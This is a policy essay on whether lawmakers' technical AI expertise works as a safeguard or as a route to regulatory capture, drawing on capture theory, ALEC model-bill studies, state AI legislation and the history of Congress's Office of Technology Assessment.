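# Is technical AI expertise among lawmakers a safeguard or a capture risk?

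## What expertise and capture mean, and how to tell them apart

In debates about regulation, technical expertise means knowing how a product works well enough to test claims about it. Regulatory capture means that an industry's rules, or their enforcement, serve the industry at the public's expense. Scholars have argued for more than half a century about how the two are related in fields such as railroads, banking and medicine. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed the argument because legislatures now want to regulate a technology that changes within months and that a few companies understand far better than anyone in government.

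One side of the dispute holds that officials who do not understand AI must believe whatever the companies say about it. Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, spoke to more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who said they have rarely or never used the technology. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no." In the same month, McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reported that Senate offices may use chatbots such as ChatGPT but are not authorized to use the more advanced tools at the center of the safety debate. A law paper, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), adds that policymakers who recognize how little they know turn to those who know more, and that the dominant technology companies supplying the answers have a stake in the outcome.

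Others worry that officials who learn AI from the companies may come to think as the companies do. Moran (2026) writes in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. The worry also exists on the right, where Aiden Buzzetti of the Bull Moose Project warned lawmakers in the Washington Examiner's *It's time to remove policymakers from the pocket of Big Tech* that humility about AI should not lead them to hand policy to experts who stand to gain from it.

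Moran, who writes for a watchdog group called the Revolving Door Project, still wants Congress to hire its own technical staff, as it did until 1995. Nearly everyone, including both supporters and critics of the industry, wants more knowledge in government. They disagree about whether government can get it without also adopting the industry's assumptions.

To push back, officials need to know things like whether an outside audit of an AI model would take a week or a year. A senator does not learn this by asking a chatbot for travel tips every day, yet some members of Congress say that anyone who oversees AI must use it regularly.

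### Lawmakers, staff and regulators

The word "officials" covers people in different positions. Lawmakers are elected, vote on hundreds of subjects and answer to voters. Their staff read the drafts, meet the lobbyists and tell the lawmaker what a bill would do. Regulators apply and enforce the law. Voters cannot remove a regulator, who may spend a whole career on one industry and may hope to work in it one day.

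A lawmaker needs enough expertise to know whom to believe, an aide needs enough to spot a clause that would make the bill ineffective, and a regulator needs enough to inspect a product and argue with the engineers who made it. Most research on capture concerns regulators, and its findings do not necessarily apply to legislators.

### What capture means

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry gains a great deal from a favorable rule, while each voter loses only a little and so has hardly any reason to study the question. The industry gives a political party votes and resources in return for the rule.

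Stigler's best example is trucking. By the early 1930s trucks were taking business from the railroads, and every state limited their size and weight. Stigler found looser weight limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where good roads were common, and where rail freight traveled long distances, over which trucks competed poorly. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train. That rule could pass without any legislator misunderstanding trucks, and on Stigler's account a better-informed legislature might well have passed it too. He thought it pointless to scold the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, for favoring railroads, because only a change in its political support would change its conduct.

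Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Later writers have used it freely, sometimes for any rule that a company likes. Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Someone who alleges capture should first state what the public interest is, in a form that evidence could prove wrong, and then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. Finally, they should show that the industry intended the move and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

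Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, from weak capture, where industry influence has made a rule less valuable but the rule still does more good than harm. This matters for AI because critics often treat any sign of influence as a reason to abandon a law or an agency.

A famous letter that scholars have quoted for generations as proof of capture falls short of their standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The older the commission grew, Olney wrote, the "more inclined it will be found to take the business and railroad view." As Carpenter and Moss observe, the letter proves only that one interested lawyer expected capture, not that the commission went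 on to take the railroad view.

Capture can happen without bribes. Zingales (2014) argues in *Preventing Economists' Capture* that capture is so common because ordinary economic incentives drive it, and that illegal behavior would be easier to fight. For example, an official who learns how one industry works gains skills that are worth most to that industry.

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, uses "cultural capture" to mean influence that works through shared and mostly unspoken assumptions. Kwak argues that regulators favor the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. The evidence comes mainly from psychology experiments and the conduct of American bank regulators before 2008. Cultural capture is hard to prove because a regulator who sides with a bank may believe, after honest thought,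 that the bank is right. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) writes, "I completely concede the identification problem."

### Dependence without persuasion

Officials can also serve an industry without changing their opinions, through information dependence, which means relying on the regulated industry for the facts, analysis or draft text that a decision requires. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) gives the clearest account of how this affects legislators.

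Hall and Deardorff began by asking why lobbyists mostly talk to legislators who already agree with them. If lobbyists bought votes or changed minds, they would spend their time on undecided legislators. Contributions also look too small to buy votes. One careful study of farm bills, which Hall and Deardorff cite, implied that an extra $180 in contributions could buy a vote in 1985. Legislators also give access to research groups that have no campaign money to give.

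They argue that lobbying works as a subsidy. Influencing policy takes work, and legislators care about more issues than they have the time and staff to handle. Lobbyists provide free analysis, political intelligence and help with legislative work to legislators who already want roughly what the group wants. The legislators' positions stay the same, but they do more work on that cause relative to their others.

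A study that compares votes before and after an AI company's briefing may therefore find no change, even if the company's help decided which bills lawmakers wrote and how those bills defined their terms. The same reasoning also suggests why in-house experts might matter even to lawmakers who feel sure of their views, since a publicly paid specialist eases the same shortage of time and labor without the company choosing which causes get help.

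Regulators can depend on an industry even for their expertise. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* models a legislature deciding whether to hand a subject to an agency when the firm holds nearly all the knowledge of what each policy would do. In this model, the agency can learn only by watching the firm's efforts to regulate itself, so its expertise comes from the relationship that critics want to cut.

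How much of this happens with AI in practice is hard to measure. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea of information capture, in which companies swamp an agency with technical material until it cannot manage without them. The study extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses offered less evidence overall, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The paper concludes that there is little support for public comments alone as a means of information capture.

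The study counts citations in documents that agencies publish or release on request, so it misses phone calls to legislative aides and technical briefings held before anyone has drafted a proposal. The result is good evidence about one open channel into agencies but provides little evidence about Congress.

### The view that expertise is beside the point

A third position rejects the terms of the dispute, holding that many decisions about AI depend on values and power and that talk of technical difficulty mostly serves people who would rather have no rules. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that executives such as Eric Schmidt, Google's former CEO, feed the perception that AI is too hard for Congress to understand. She called it "a convenient narrative" that moves accountability away from the people the public has entrusted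 with it and toward the industry that benefits.

Common Dreams' *Mainstream Media Gives Congress an Unearned Redemption Arc on AI* (2023) contains a historical version of the argument that lawmakers can regulate a technology without technical expertise. *The New York Times* had cited railroads as an example of slow lawmaking about a daunting technology, because Congress took more than 50 years after steam trains appeared to control railroad prices. But a legislator does not need to know how a locomotive works to decide whether a railroad may charge a farmer double, and deference to business could explain the delay just as well. Representative Frank Pallone similarly told Otterbein and colleagues that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the law should regulate it.

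This is persuasive for much of AI policy. A citizen with no engineering training can judge whether the police should be allowed to use software to predict crime, or who should pay when a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. But the commission that Congress created to regulate railroads became the standard example of a captured regulator, even though controlling prices required no knowledge of engines. An industry can capture the regulation of even a political subject, because regulators need information that the industry has, such as what it costs to run a train.

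Some AI rules do depend on technical facts. If a law requires a test for dangerous abilities, it matters whether the test can detect them. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, asked people on several sides about industry influence. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a group affiliated with a political committee that spends money on the industry's behalf, said that keeping companies out of the room "sets the table for ignorant policy." Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has a less obvious stake but made a similar point. He said governments are so far behind that they often do not know what questions to ask, and that companies have distinct knowledge of how well tests of their models work.

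Jeff Hauser, who directs the Revolving Door Project, wanted government to collect as much information as possible from the companies, but he thought they should be the subjects of regulation "rather than its author." The disagreement is therefore narrower than it sounds, and the hard part is how a lawmaker who cannot check the companies' testimony should judge it.

### How much an adviser's word is worth

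A hypothetical state senator is considering a bill that would require AI developers to admit outside auditors. Before hearing from anyone, she thinks there is a 30% chance that the rule is infeasible. Then someone tells her that it is. How much should that change her estimate?

That depends on how often this source would say so if the rule were infeasible (call it *T*) and how often it would say so if the rule would work perfectly well (call it *F*). By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, her new estimate should be

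(0.30 × *T*) / (0.30 × *T* + 0.70 × *F*).

| Who says "infeasible" | *T* | *F* | Her estimate should become |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that always says so | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| A neutral adviser who is right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| An adviser who leans toward the company | 100% | 50% | 46% |

She learns nothing from the company's statement, even if it is true, because the company would have said the same thing either way. The neutral adviser's report of a problem changes her estimate a lot. The leaning adviser always reports real problems but also reports a problem in half the cases where none exists, so the same report from that adviser should raise her estimate of the chance of a problem to only 46%.

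Suppose she mistakes the leaning adviser for the neutral one. When the adviser calls a rule infeasible, she thinks it has a 63% chance of failing, but the correct figure is 46%. If she drops any rule she thinks is more likely than not to fail, she drops this one, though she would have kept it if she had known which adviser she had. Across 100 such bills, the leaning adviser calls 65 rules infeasible, 35 of which would have worked. The neutral adviser wrongly calls 14 infeasible.

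An adviser's lean does harm when it is hidden, but an adviser whose lean she knows is still useful. If that adviser says a rule is feasible, she can be certain that it is, because with these numbers the adviser never calls a rule feasible when it would fail. When the neutral adviser calls a rule feasible, there is still about a 10% chance that it would fail. This is the best argument for letting people with industry ties advise lawmakers, and for requiring them to disclose those ties first.

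Asking more advisers helps less when their views aren't independent. If three neutral advisers reached their views separately and all say "infeasible," the lawmaker's confidence in that claim should rise to 96%. If all three learned the subject at the same company and would always agree, it should rise only to 63%, the same as if she had asked just one of them.

In practice, the exact size of an adviser's bias is not known. The problem is worse with cultural capture, because an adviser who has absorbed an industry's outlook does not know there is anything to disclose. But an outsider can usually find out the adviser's history.

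### What to ask of each case

If expertise is a safeguard, officials with independent knowledge should reject more of the industry's false claims, and a legislature that loses its experts should rely more on lobbyists. If expertise is a channel for influence, officials who learned from the industry should move toward its positions, even where the industry is wrong. If decisions depend on values and power, training should change little, and lawmakers should vote according to party, money and constituents, whatever their technical background. More than one of these can be true at once. A trained official may catch more factual errors and still adopt the industry's view of how much regulatory burden is reasonable.

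A move toward the industry's position is weak evidence of capture by itself, since the audit rule might be infeasible. Carpenter (2014) makes the same complaint in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* about several generations of research that showed only that agency decisions correlated with what an industry wanted.

Four questions get further, and they apply equally to a bank examiner, a congressional fellow and a government laboratory that tests AI models.

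- Who paid for the expertise?
- Where did the experts come from, and where did they go next?
- Who could check what they said?
- Which decision changed?

Payments and career history are visible signs of bias, but someone has to look for them. In the Washington Examiner, Buzzetti complains that Schmidt and one of his investment funds made at least 57 investments in AI companies while he led a federal commission on AI and national security, and that public records would have shown lawmakers the conflict. Checking also keeps a company's testimony out of the first row of the table, because a firm that has to show its cost figures to a rival expert takes a risk when it says "infeasible".

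The last question, whether the influence changed a decision, matters because influence that changes no decision is not capture. Most accounts skip it. Tran and colleagues report an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment, especially one from a well-funded group, and then reject it, so counting citations would badly overstate influence.

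### Choosing to learn and being changed by it

All four answers can fail because people do not become experts at random. Kwak quotes the observation that people who seek work at an environmental agency probably already hold strong views on the environment. Their zeal on the job is therefore weak evidence of what the agency taught them.

Suppose that 40 of 100 legislators oppose audit rules for AI, and a company offers all 100 a free course. Thirty of the 40 opponents sign up because they like the company, and ten of the other 60 also sign up. The course changes nobody's mind, but afterward 75% of the graduates oppose the rules, compared with 17% of those who didn't attend. The gap comes entirely from who chose to enroll, though it looks like indoctrination.

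The people who brief legislators also choose whom to brief. If Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbyists spend their time on allies, the legislators who get the most briefings will have had the friendliest voting records before the first one. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, described the same difficulty in work on cultural capture, where the hard part was telling it apart from "plain old ideology."

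Comparing trained and untrained officials is more reliable when a lottery, rather than the officials' own preferences, decides who gets the training. Psychologists use random assignment in this way to study group loyalty. In one experiment, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than others, and prior friendship could not explain this because the army had assigned the platoons at random. Legislatures almost never assign training by lottery. The next best option is to follow the same people before and after training, or to compare those who took a course early with those who had signed up but not yet attended.

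If a company's course attracts only people who already agree with the company, closing it will change few votes. But if the course persuades people who came with open minds, it matters who teaches it, and a legislature would have good reason to fund its own.

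## State legislatures that borrow bills from business groups

American state legislatures show what lawmakers do when they lack time and expertise. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Understaffed state Legislatures can give business the opportunity*, described 16 states where legislators, on average, spent about half their time on the job, earned barely $20,000 a year and had very little staff. In 1981 Lawrence Pratt, a Virginia legislator, complained that nobody could read more than 1,600 complicated bills in a five-week session.

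Pratt was raising money for the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings state legislators and companies together to write model bills, drafts that legislators can introduce in their own states. According to the letter, ALEC could provide staff for $4,000 to read the bills and report to key legislators. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, treats this as the kind of lobbying that Hall and Deardorff described, in which a group gives free labor to legislators who already tend to agree with it.

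### How a model bill becomes law

Conservative activists founded the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) in 1973. By 2014 it reported having several hundred companies and about 2,000 legislators as members. The legislators were mostly Republicans and made up roughly a third of all state lawmakers. Membership cost legislators $50 a year and companies between $7,000 and $25,000, and companies could pay up to $50,000 more to sponsor an event. Pfizer, AT&T, Exxon and Koch all had seats on ALEC's private-sector board of advisors. Google and Facebook announced in 2014 that they would stop working with the group.

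A model bill starts in one of ALEC's task forces, where legislators and company representatives agree on a text. ALEC's board then approves it, and the group circulates it at conferences, in publications and on its website. A legislator introduces it in their own state, sometimes with changes. ALEC also answers legislators' research questions and supplies expert witnesses for hearings. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, fondly recalled bringing ideas back from ALEC meetings to "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

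Outsiders write most of these bills. ALEC's senior director of policy said the writers include companies, attorneys and legislative counsels. The largest private prison firms helped develop bills for mandatory minimum sentences, which keep prisons full. When cities began to require paid sick leave, the National Restaurant Association worked with ALEC to distribute a bill that would let states override those requirements.

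*The New York Times* found in minutes of ALEC's meetings that corporate members sometimes killed drafts that most of the lawmakers preferred, although ALEC says legislators have the final say over what it adopts. Some legislators defend the group as useful. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon representative, called it "a great resource." His staff consisted of his wife, who worked half time, and an aide who came in three days a week.

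Legislators have borrowed bills from the left too. According to the Star Tribune, dozens of bills in Minnesota, including a ban on assault weapons, came from a progressive group now called the State Innovation Exchange. Its director, Jessie Ulibarri, said that the group no longer provides model bills and that many of the legislators it helps are teachers or parents with no background in policy.

ALEC's secrecy is harder to defend than its help with drafting bills. Harvard Political Review's *Ghostwriting the Government* reported that ALEC drafts its policies in sessions with no public minutes, and that its bills carry no attribution when legislators introduce them. ALEC says it does this to respect its members' privacy. But a legislator who would discount a prison company's advice on sentencing cannot do so without knowing that the company helped write the bill.

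### The records from 1995

Hertel-Fernandez obtained a leaked ALEC scorecard of the model bills that became law in each state in 1995. It listed 231 enactments in 49 states, omitting Kentucky because its legislature did not meet that year. Virginia enacted 21, while the median state enacted three. ALEC had a motive to exaggerate its success, so Hertel-Fernandez checked the entries for ten states against actual legislation and matched nearly all of them.

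He used three measures of each legislature's capacity to make policy. The first, calculated from a 1995 survey of legislators, was the ratio of time spent on work such as campaigning and helping constituents to time spent studying bills and building support for them. The others were spending per member, excluding salaries, and an index of "professionalism" that combines salaries, spending on resources and session length. The survey also recorded whether legislators counted businesses or labor unions among their strongest supporters, and a separate index measured how liberal each state's government was.

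His statistical model predicts how many ALEC bills a state would enact at either end of each scale, with the other factors held constant.

| What differs between states | ALEC bills at one end | ALEC bills at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators' time on policy | 14 (least time) | about 2 (most time) |
| Legislators' strongest supporters | 6 (most business) | 3 (most labor) |
| Ideology of the government | 8 (most conservative) | 3 (most liberal) |

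A typical difference in professionalism (one standard deviation) was worth nearly two bills.

Hertel-Fernandez argues that scarce resources matter most where legislators already sympathize with business. The predicted gap between the most and least professional legislatures is 11 ALEC bills in the most conservative state but only three in the most liberal one, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

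He found a similar pattern among 1,236 legislators in ten states, using committee leadership posts as a sign of access to staff. Members with no such post took about 17% of their bills from ALEC, and members with three or more took 7%. For the most conservative legislator, the shares were 35% and 10%.

The evidence that ideology and scarcity each matter is stronger than the evidence that they reinforce each other. The terms that test for reinforcement are not statistically significant in either analysis. The state model also estimates proportional changes, so the same percentage reduction removes more bills from a state that starts with many. This accounts for part of the difference between 11 and three.

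Some legislators used ALEC's bills without sharing its politics. About 36% of the non-Republicans in the ten states introduced or sponsored at least one. Patrick Hope, co-chair of Virginia's Progressive Caucus, said that even some of its members did so, thinking the bills were simply pro-business. "We don't have the staff, we don't know what we don't know," Hope said. His account is the clearest sign in the study that better information might have changed a decision.

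### Tracing copied text

In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin (2015) compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobbying group with all state legislation from 1995 to 2013. Their percentages imply a total of roughly 1.3 million bills. They used a two-stage supervised classifier, a program that learns to sort documents from examples people have labeled. It identifies bills that share a proposal's specific language and bills that share only its underlying concepts, which can include bills a sponsor has reworded.

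Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin estimate that legislators derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones from business groups' proposals, or about 0.8% and 0.7% of the totals. The share does not rise between introduction and enactment, so these bills passed no more easily than others. They were more common in legislatures with part-time members, few staff and short sessions. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin also find that enacting these bills, despite their small number, lowered top income tax rates and increased inequality.

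Text searches of bills cannot find proposals that never leaked or detect a lobbyist persuading a committee chair to let a bill die. They can also make coincidence look like copying. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on "Copycat Legislation," from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* warns reporters that most opioid bills contain the same standard definition of opioids, and that seat belt laws are nearly identical in many states for harmless reasons.

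To find copied bills, journalists at *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity compared about a million bills with model legislation from a wider range of groups. More than 10,000 matched, and more than 2,100 of those became law (summarized in Boing Boing, 2019).

Not all borrowed text comes from interest groups, though. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, studied nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014. For each new law they found the most similar earlier law and scored the resemblance from 0 to 100 using cosine similarity, a technique for detecting plagiarism. It treats each bill as a list of word counts, multiplies the two lists together and divides by their lengths:

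similarity = 100 × (*A* · *B*) / (|*A*| × |*B*|).

If one bill used "operator" twice and "minor" once, and another used "operator" once and "minor" twice, the score would be 100 × 4/5, or 80. The measure ignores word order, so "a parent may sue an operator" and "an operator may sue a parent" would score 100. Small edits can therefore matter more than the score reflects. Oklahoma's "stand your ground" law on self-defense scored 88 when compared with Florida's, but Oklahoma had extended the right to use deadly force to people at work.

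The more professional a legislature was, the less it copied. The statistical model predicts that the same bill would score about 21 points lower in California, which has the most professional legislature, than in New Hampshire, which has the least professional. The existence of a model bill raised the score by about nine points.

Professional legislatures also copied less on the six policies for which Hansen and colleagues found no model bill. So understaffed legislatures copy from whoever has already done the work, often another state. *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2022) compares more than 2,400 state bills that challenged national policies with more than 1,000 model bills, and concludes that lawmakers more often write bills themselves or borrow from other states than use model bills.

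Legislators who copy a bill without checking it can copy its errors, whoever wrote it. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, a mistake that legislators had copied from an American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) draft.

### Experience and term limits

Some states limit how many terms a legislator may serve. Critics worry that inexperienced members will rely on lobbyists, who face no such limits. The evidence that term limits increase copying is mixed. Garrett and Jansa found in 2015 that states with term limits borrowed more language. The model used by Hansen and colleagues showed an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

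Research on individual legislators is also divided. According to LSE's *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, the political scientist Mary Kroeger found that legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC bills. This seems to contradict Hertel-Fernandez, but veterans who introduce many bills could be more likely to use an ALEC draft at least once and still take a smaller share of their bills from ALEC. If Kroeger is right, forcing out veterans might not weaken ALEC. These studies trace text rather than influence, so they cannot show whether newcomers trust lobbyists more.

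### Capacity and technical knowledge

These studies all measure money, time, staff or seniority, not whether anyone in the legislature understood the subject of a bill. A legislature could hire 20 more lawyers and still have nobody able to judge whether a test for dangerous abilities in an AI model works. The evidence that more general staff reduce copying is also uncertain. When Hansen and colleagues considered pay, session length and staff spending together, only staff spending was associated with less copying, and that result lost statistical significance under a method with looser assumptions.

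Well-staffed legislatures also differ from poorly staffed ones in wealth, population and politics. In 1995 California's legislators introduced 41 ALEC bills and New York's 37, among the highest totals in the country, yet both states ranked near the bottom for enactments. Their staff may have spotted the bills' faults, or their majorities may have disliked the bills. Hertel-Fernandez controlled for ideology, but with only 49 states he could add few other controls. Comparing legislators within the same state avoids some of this difficulty, although members who win committee posts may differ from those who do not. Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that he cannot show statistically that the same legislators would have rejected ALEC's bills if they had received more help.

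Even when legislatures have more staff, interest groups may still have other ways to influence them. The political scientist Lynda Powell argues that interest groups have more sway in professional legislatures because seats there are worth more and campaigns cost more. Mary Kroeger's research on bills that outside groups sponsor in California finds that groups play a large role in drafting legislation, according to the Rooney Center's *Mary Kroeger (University of Rochester)* (2019).

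The result most relevant to AI comes from *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2020), which extended the research to 18 policies. Better-resourced legislatures again rewrote borrowed bills more on average, but on complex policies, poorly resourced legislatures rewrote them about as much as the others. If AI bills follow this pattern, these legislatures will not simply copy the bills they receive. However, text comparison shows only that the wording changed, and the changes may also have come from lobbyists, who can supply amendments as easily as bills.

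### AI bills in the states

MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counted fewer than 200 state AI bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 in 2026, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). These totals overstate how much regulation AI companies face. Of 1,136 bills in 2025, 136 became law, and only 26 of those directly regulated AI companies, according to the Institute for Family Studies (2026).

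The shortage of time is also an argument against regulating. The Free State Foundation complains in *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) that lawmakers have had little chance to study the costs and benefits of rules for such a new technology. That is equally a reason to hire people who can study those costs and benefits.

So far, the clearest borrowing in AI law is between states. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports that legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, and that 14 became law by July, eight in Republican-controlled states and six in Democratic ones. Most build on 2025 laws in California and New York, which require warnings that a chatbot is not human and protections against self-harm. Republican-backed bills are more likely to include strong age checks and parental oversight.

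States have also chosen different combinations of rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California and New York require developers of these models to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois added yearly outside audits, while Connecticut enacted only the whistleblower protections.

Borrowing bills lets smaller states use the work of two large legislatures at no cost to their own taxpayers. But any mistake or concession to industry in the original can spread with the text. Fourteen similar laws are therefore not 14 independent judgments that a rule works, and the opinions of three advisers trained at one company are not independent either.

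Groups outside the legislature also draft AI laws. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and DU CAID's *State Spotlight* describes the replacement that a governor's workgroup proposed. Brennen reports that legislators revised the law in 2026 and greatly narrowed its scope. A workgroup like the governor's can offer knowledge that legislators lack, and its proposal, unlike an ALEC bill, has a known author. Lawmakers still need to know who sat on the group and who paid them.

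Technology companies have a reason to want states to adopt the same bill text. In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a trade association for these companies objects that states' differing definitions and enforcement standards raise costs, and asks for a consistent national approach. If Congress does not provide one, a model bill that many states adopt would resolve much of this complaint.

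Joshua Jansa, a political scientist who studied copied laws, told Route Fifty (2022) that a copied policy is better than none but less successful than one a state has customized. AI laws may need less customizing than most, because a chatbot is the same product in Ohio and Oregon. But enforcement agencies differ, and a state that copies an audit rule from California may have no engineers to read the audits.

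## The Office of Technology Assessment and its successors

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), staffed with its own scientists and engineers, to do technology assessment, which means analyzing a technology's likely effects and a legislature's policy options. Congress closed the office in 1995. Many people who want lawmakers to have in-house experts on AI, including Moran, cite it as the precedent.

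The legislators who founded OTA worried less about companies than about the executive branch. Federal agencies were proposing vast scientific programs, and committees had to judge them largely on the agencies' own testimony. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a program. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that the agencies' experts left Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned," according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress had the same information dependence on federal agencies that it now has on AI companies.

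The law required executive agencies to give OTA information on request and let OTA's board subpoena witnesses and documents. But it also barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities, so OTA could check other people's measurements but not make its own.

### One assessment from start to finish

OTA's staff usually knew a request was coming, because they talked with committee aides and suggested topics. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cited a Senate aide who said the office was continually "lobbying" legislators to ask for studies.

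A committee's chair formally requested a study, often jointly with its senior member from the other party. The director then sent a proposal to the Technology Assessment Board, whose voting members were three senators and three representatives from each party, and the board decided whether the study went ahead. According to Warner, the board's meetings averaged less than an hour, and it usually approved proposals by acclamation because aides had settled any objections beforehand.

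A small team at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), typically a project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant, began work on each study. For major studies, OTA also appointed an advisory panel of 12 to 20 scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labor, consumer groups and others. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticize drafts, and its members did not have to agree. OTA explained in *The Assessment Process* that it wanted "a wide diversity of views" and kept full responsibility for each report's conclusions.

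OTA said its own staff did the research and writing, but Warner wrote that it routinely gave large portions to contractors in industry and universities. As many as 100 outsiders might review a draft. The team decided which criticisms to accept, but the board received a memo listing the reviewers' main criticisms and OTA's replies. The board took about two weeks to approve a report. OTA then sent it to the committee that had asked for it, sent a summary to every member of Congress and released the report to the public.

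OTA's reports laid out policy options without recommending any. In *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player* (Reppert, 1988), Representative George Brown, a member of its board, called presenting every point of view "both a strength and a weakness." He wanted OTA to be able to name the best option. Because the office made no recommendations, companies had less to gain from influencing it, but they could still gain by keeping an option off the list or persuading the staff to overestimate its cost.

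OTA produced about 750 publications over its lifetime, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995 (legislators spoke of $22 million), or about $40,000 for each member of Congress. Roughly 200 people worked there, including temporary staff. Of the researchers, 58% had doctorates, and about 40% held temporary appointments for particular studies.

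### The missile defense reports

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." The resulting research program was the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars. OTA expected questions about it from Congress, so it hired Ashton Carter, a former OTA employee then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study whether lasers and similar weapons in space could stop a missile attack. Carter had a higher security clearance than any legislator's personal aide, and he spent three days at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory.

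*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation." The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing numerous errors. Reviewers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and on a study team for the missile defense program also attacked it, as did three scientists in a joint letter. OTA's director, John Gibbons, consulted three outside experts, who all advised him to stand by the paper, and he did.

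Warner had several fair complaints. Carter's work was a background paper, which did not need the board's approval, but newspapers and politicians treated it as OTA's official verdict. It cost $29,700, just $300 below the amount at which Gibbons would have needed the board's consent. Carter had also co-chaired a forum for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the program, and Warner described the three experts Gibbons consulted as unsympathetic to missile defense.

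These complaints concern who wrote and reviewed the paper, not whether Carter was right. Warner reported that critics had found technical errors but did not describe any. Peter Sharfman, the OTA manager who had overseen the paper, told Reppert in 1988 that its main findings had become conventional wisdom and that the missile defense program's own managers would agree with them. Sharfman had an obvious interest in saying so, but the managers could easily have contradicted him.

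OTA published the full assessment, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies*, in September 1985, following its normal procedure. Its 21-member advisory panel included executives from Rockwell, Lockheed and Martin Marietta, aerospace companies that could hope for contracts if the program grew. The panel also included Carter and Frederick Seitz, who had signed the scientists' letter against Carter's paper. The report promised to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate. Even so, OTA told Congress that protecting the American population against a determined Soviet attack did not appear to be a goal of the program, although Reagan's speech had led people to expect that it was.

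Three contractor executives sat on the panel, yet that finding went to every member of Congress. Warner had proposed letting each panel veto any part of a report it considered biased or inaccurate. A veto might have restrained a writer like Carter, but it would also have given the executives a say in whether to remove the finding.

A third Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) report, in 1988, warned that developing dependable software for missile defense would be "a formidable challenge" because nobody could test it realistically. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that the system would likely fail catastrophically the first time it was used, but OTA had written of a "significant probability" of such a failure. Gibbons and the program's director sent the press a joint letter explaining the difference.

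It is hard to name a decision that these reports changed. Senator Larry Pressler cited Carter's paper at a press conference, and Gibbons read long passages of it at a hearing, but the program was still under way four years later.

### Why the design did not save the office

Several parts of OTA's design limited what companies could gain from taking part. Congress paid for the work. Company experts had no vote on the text and had to make their case in front of rivals and critics who knew the subject. Reports printed the experts' names and employers, so readers could discount their views. The law also barred the director and deputy director from any other job, and from holding a post in an organization that did business with OTA.

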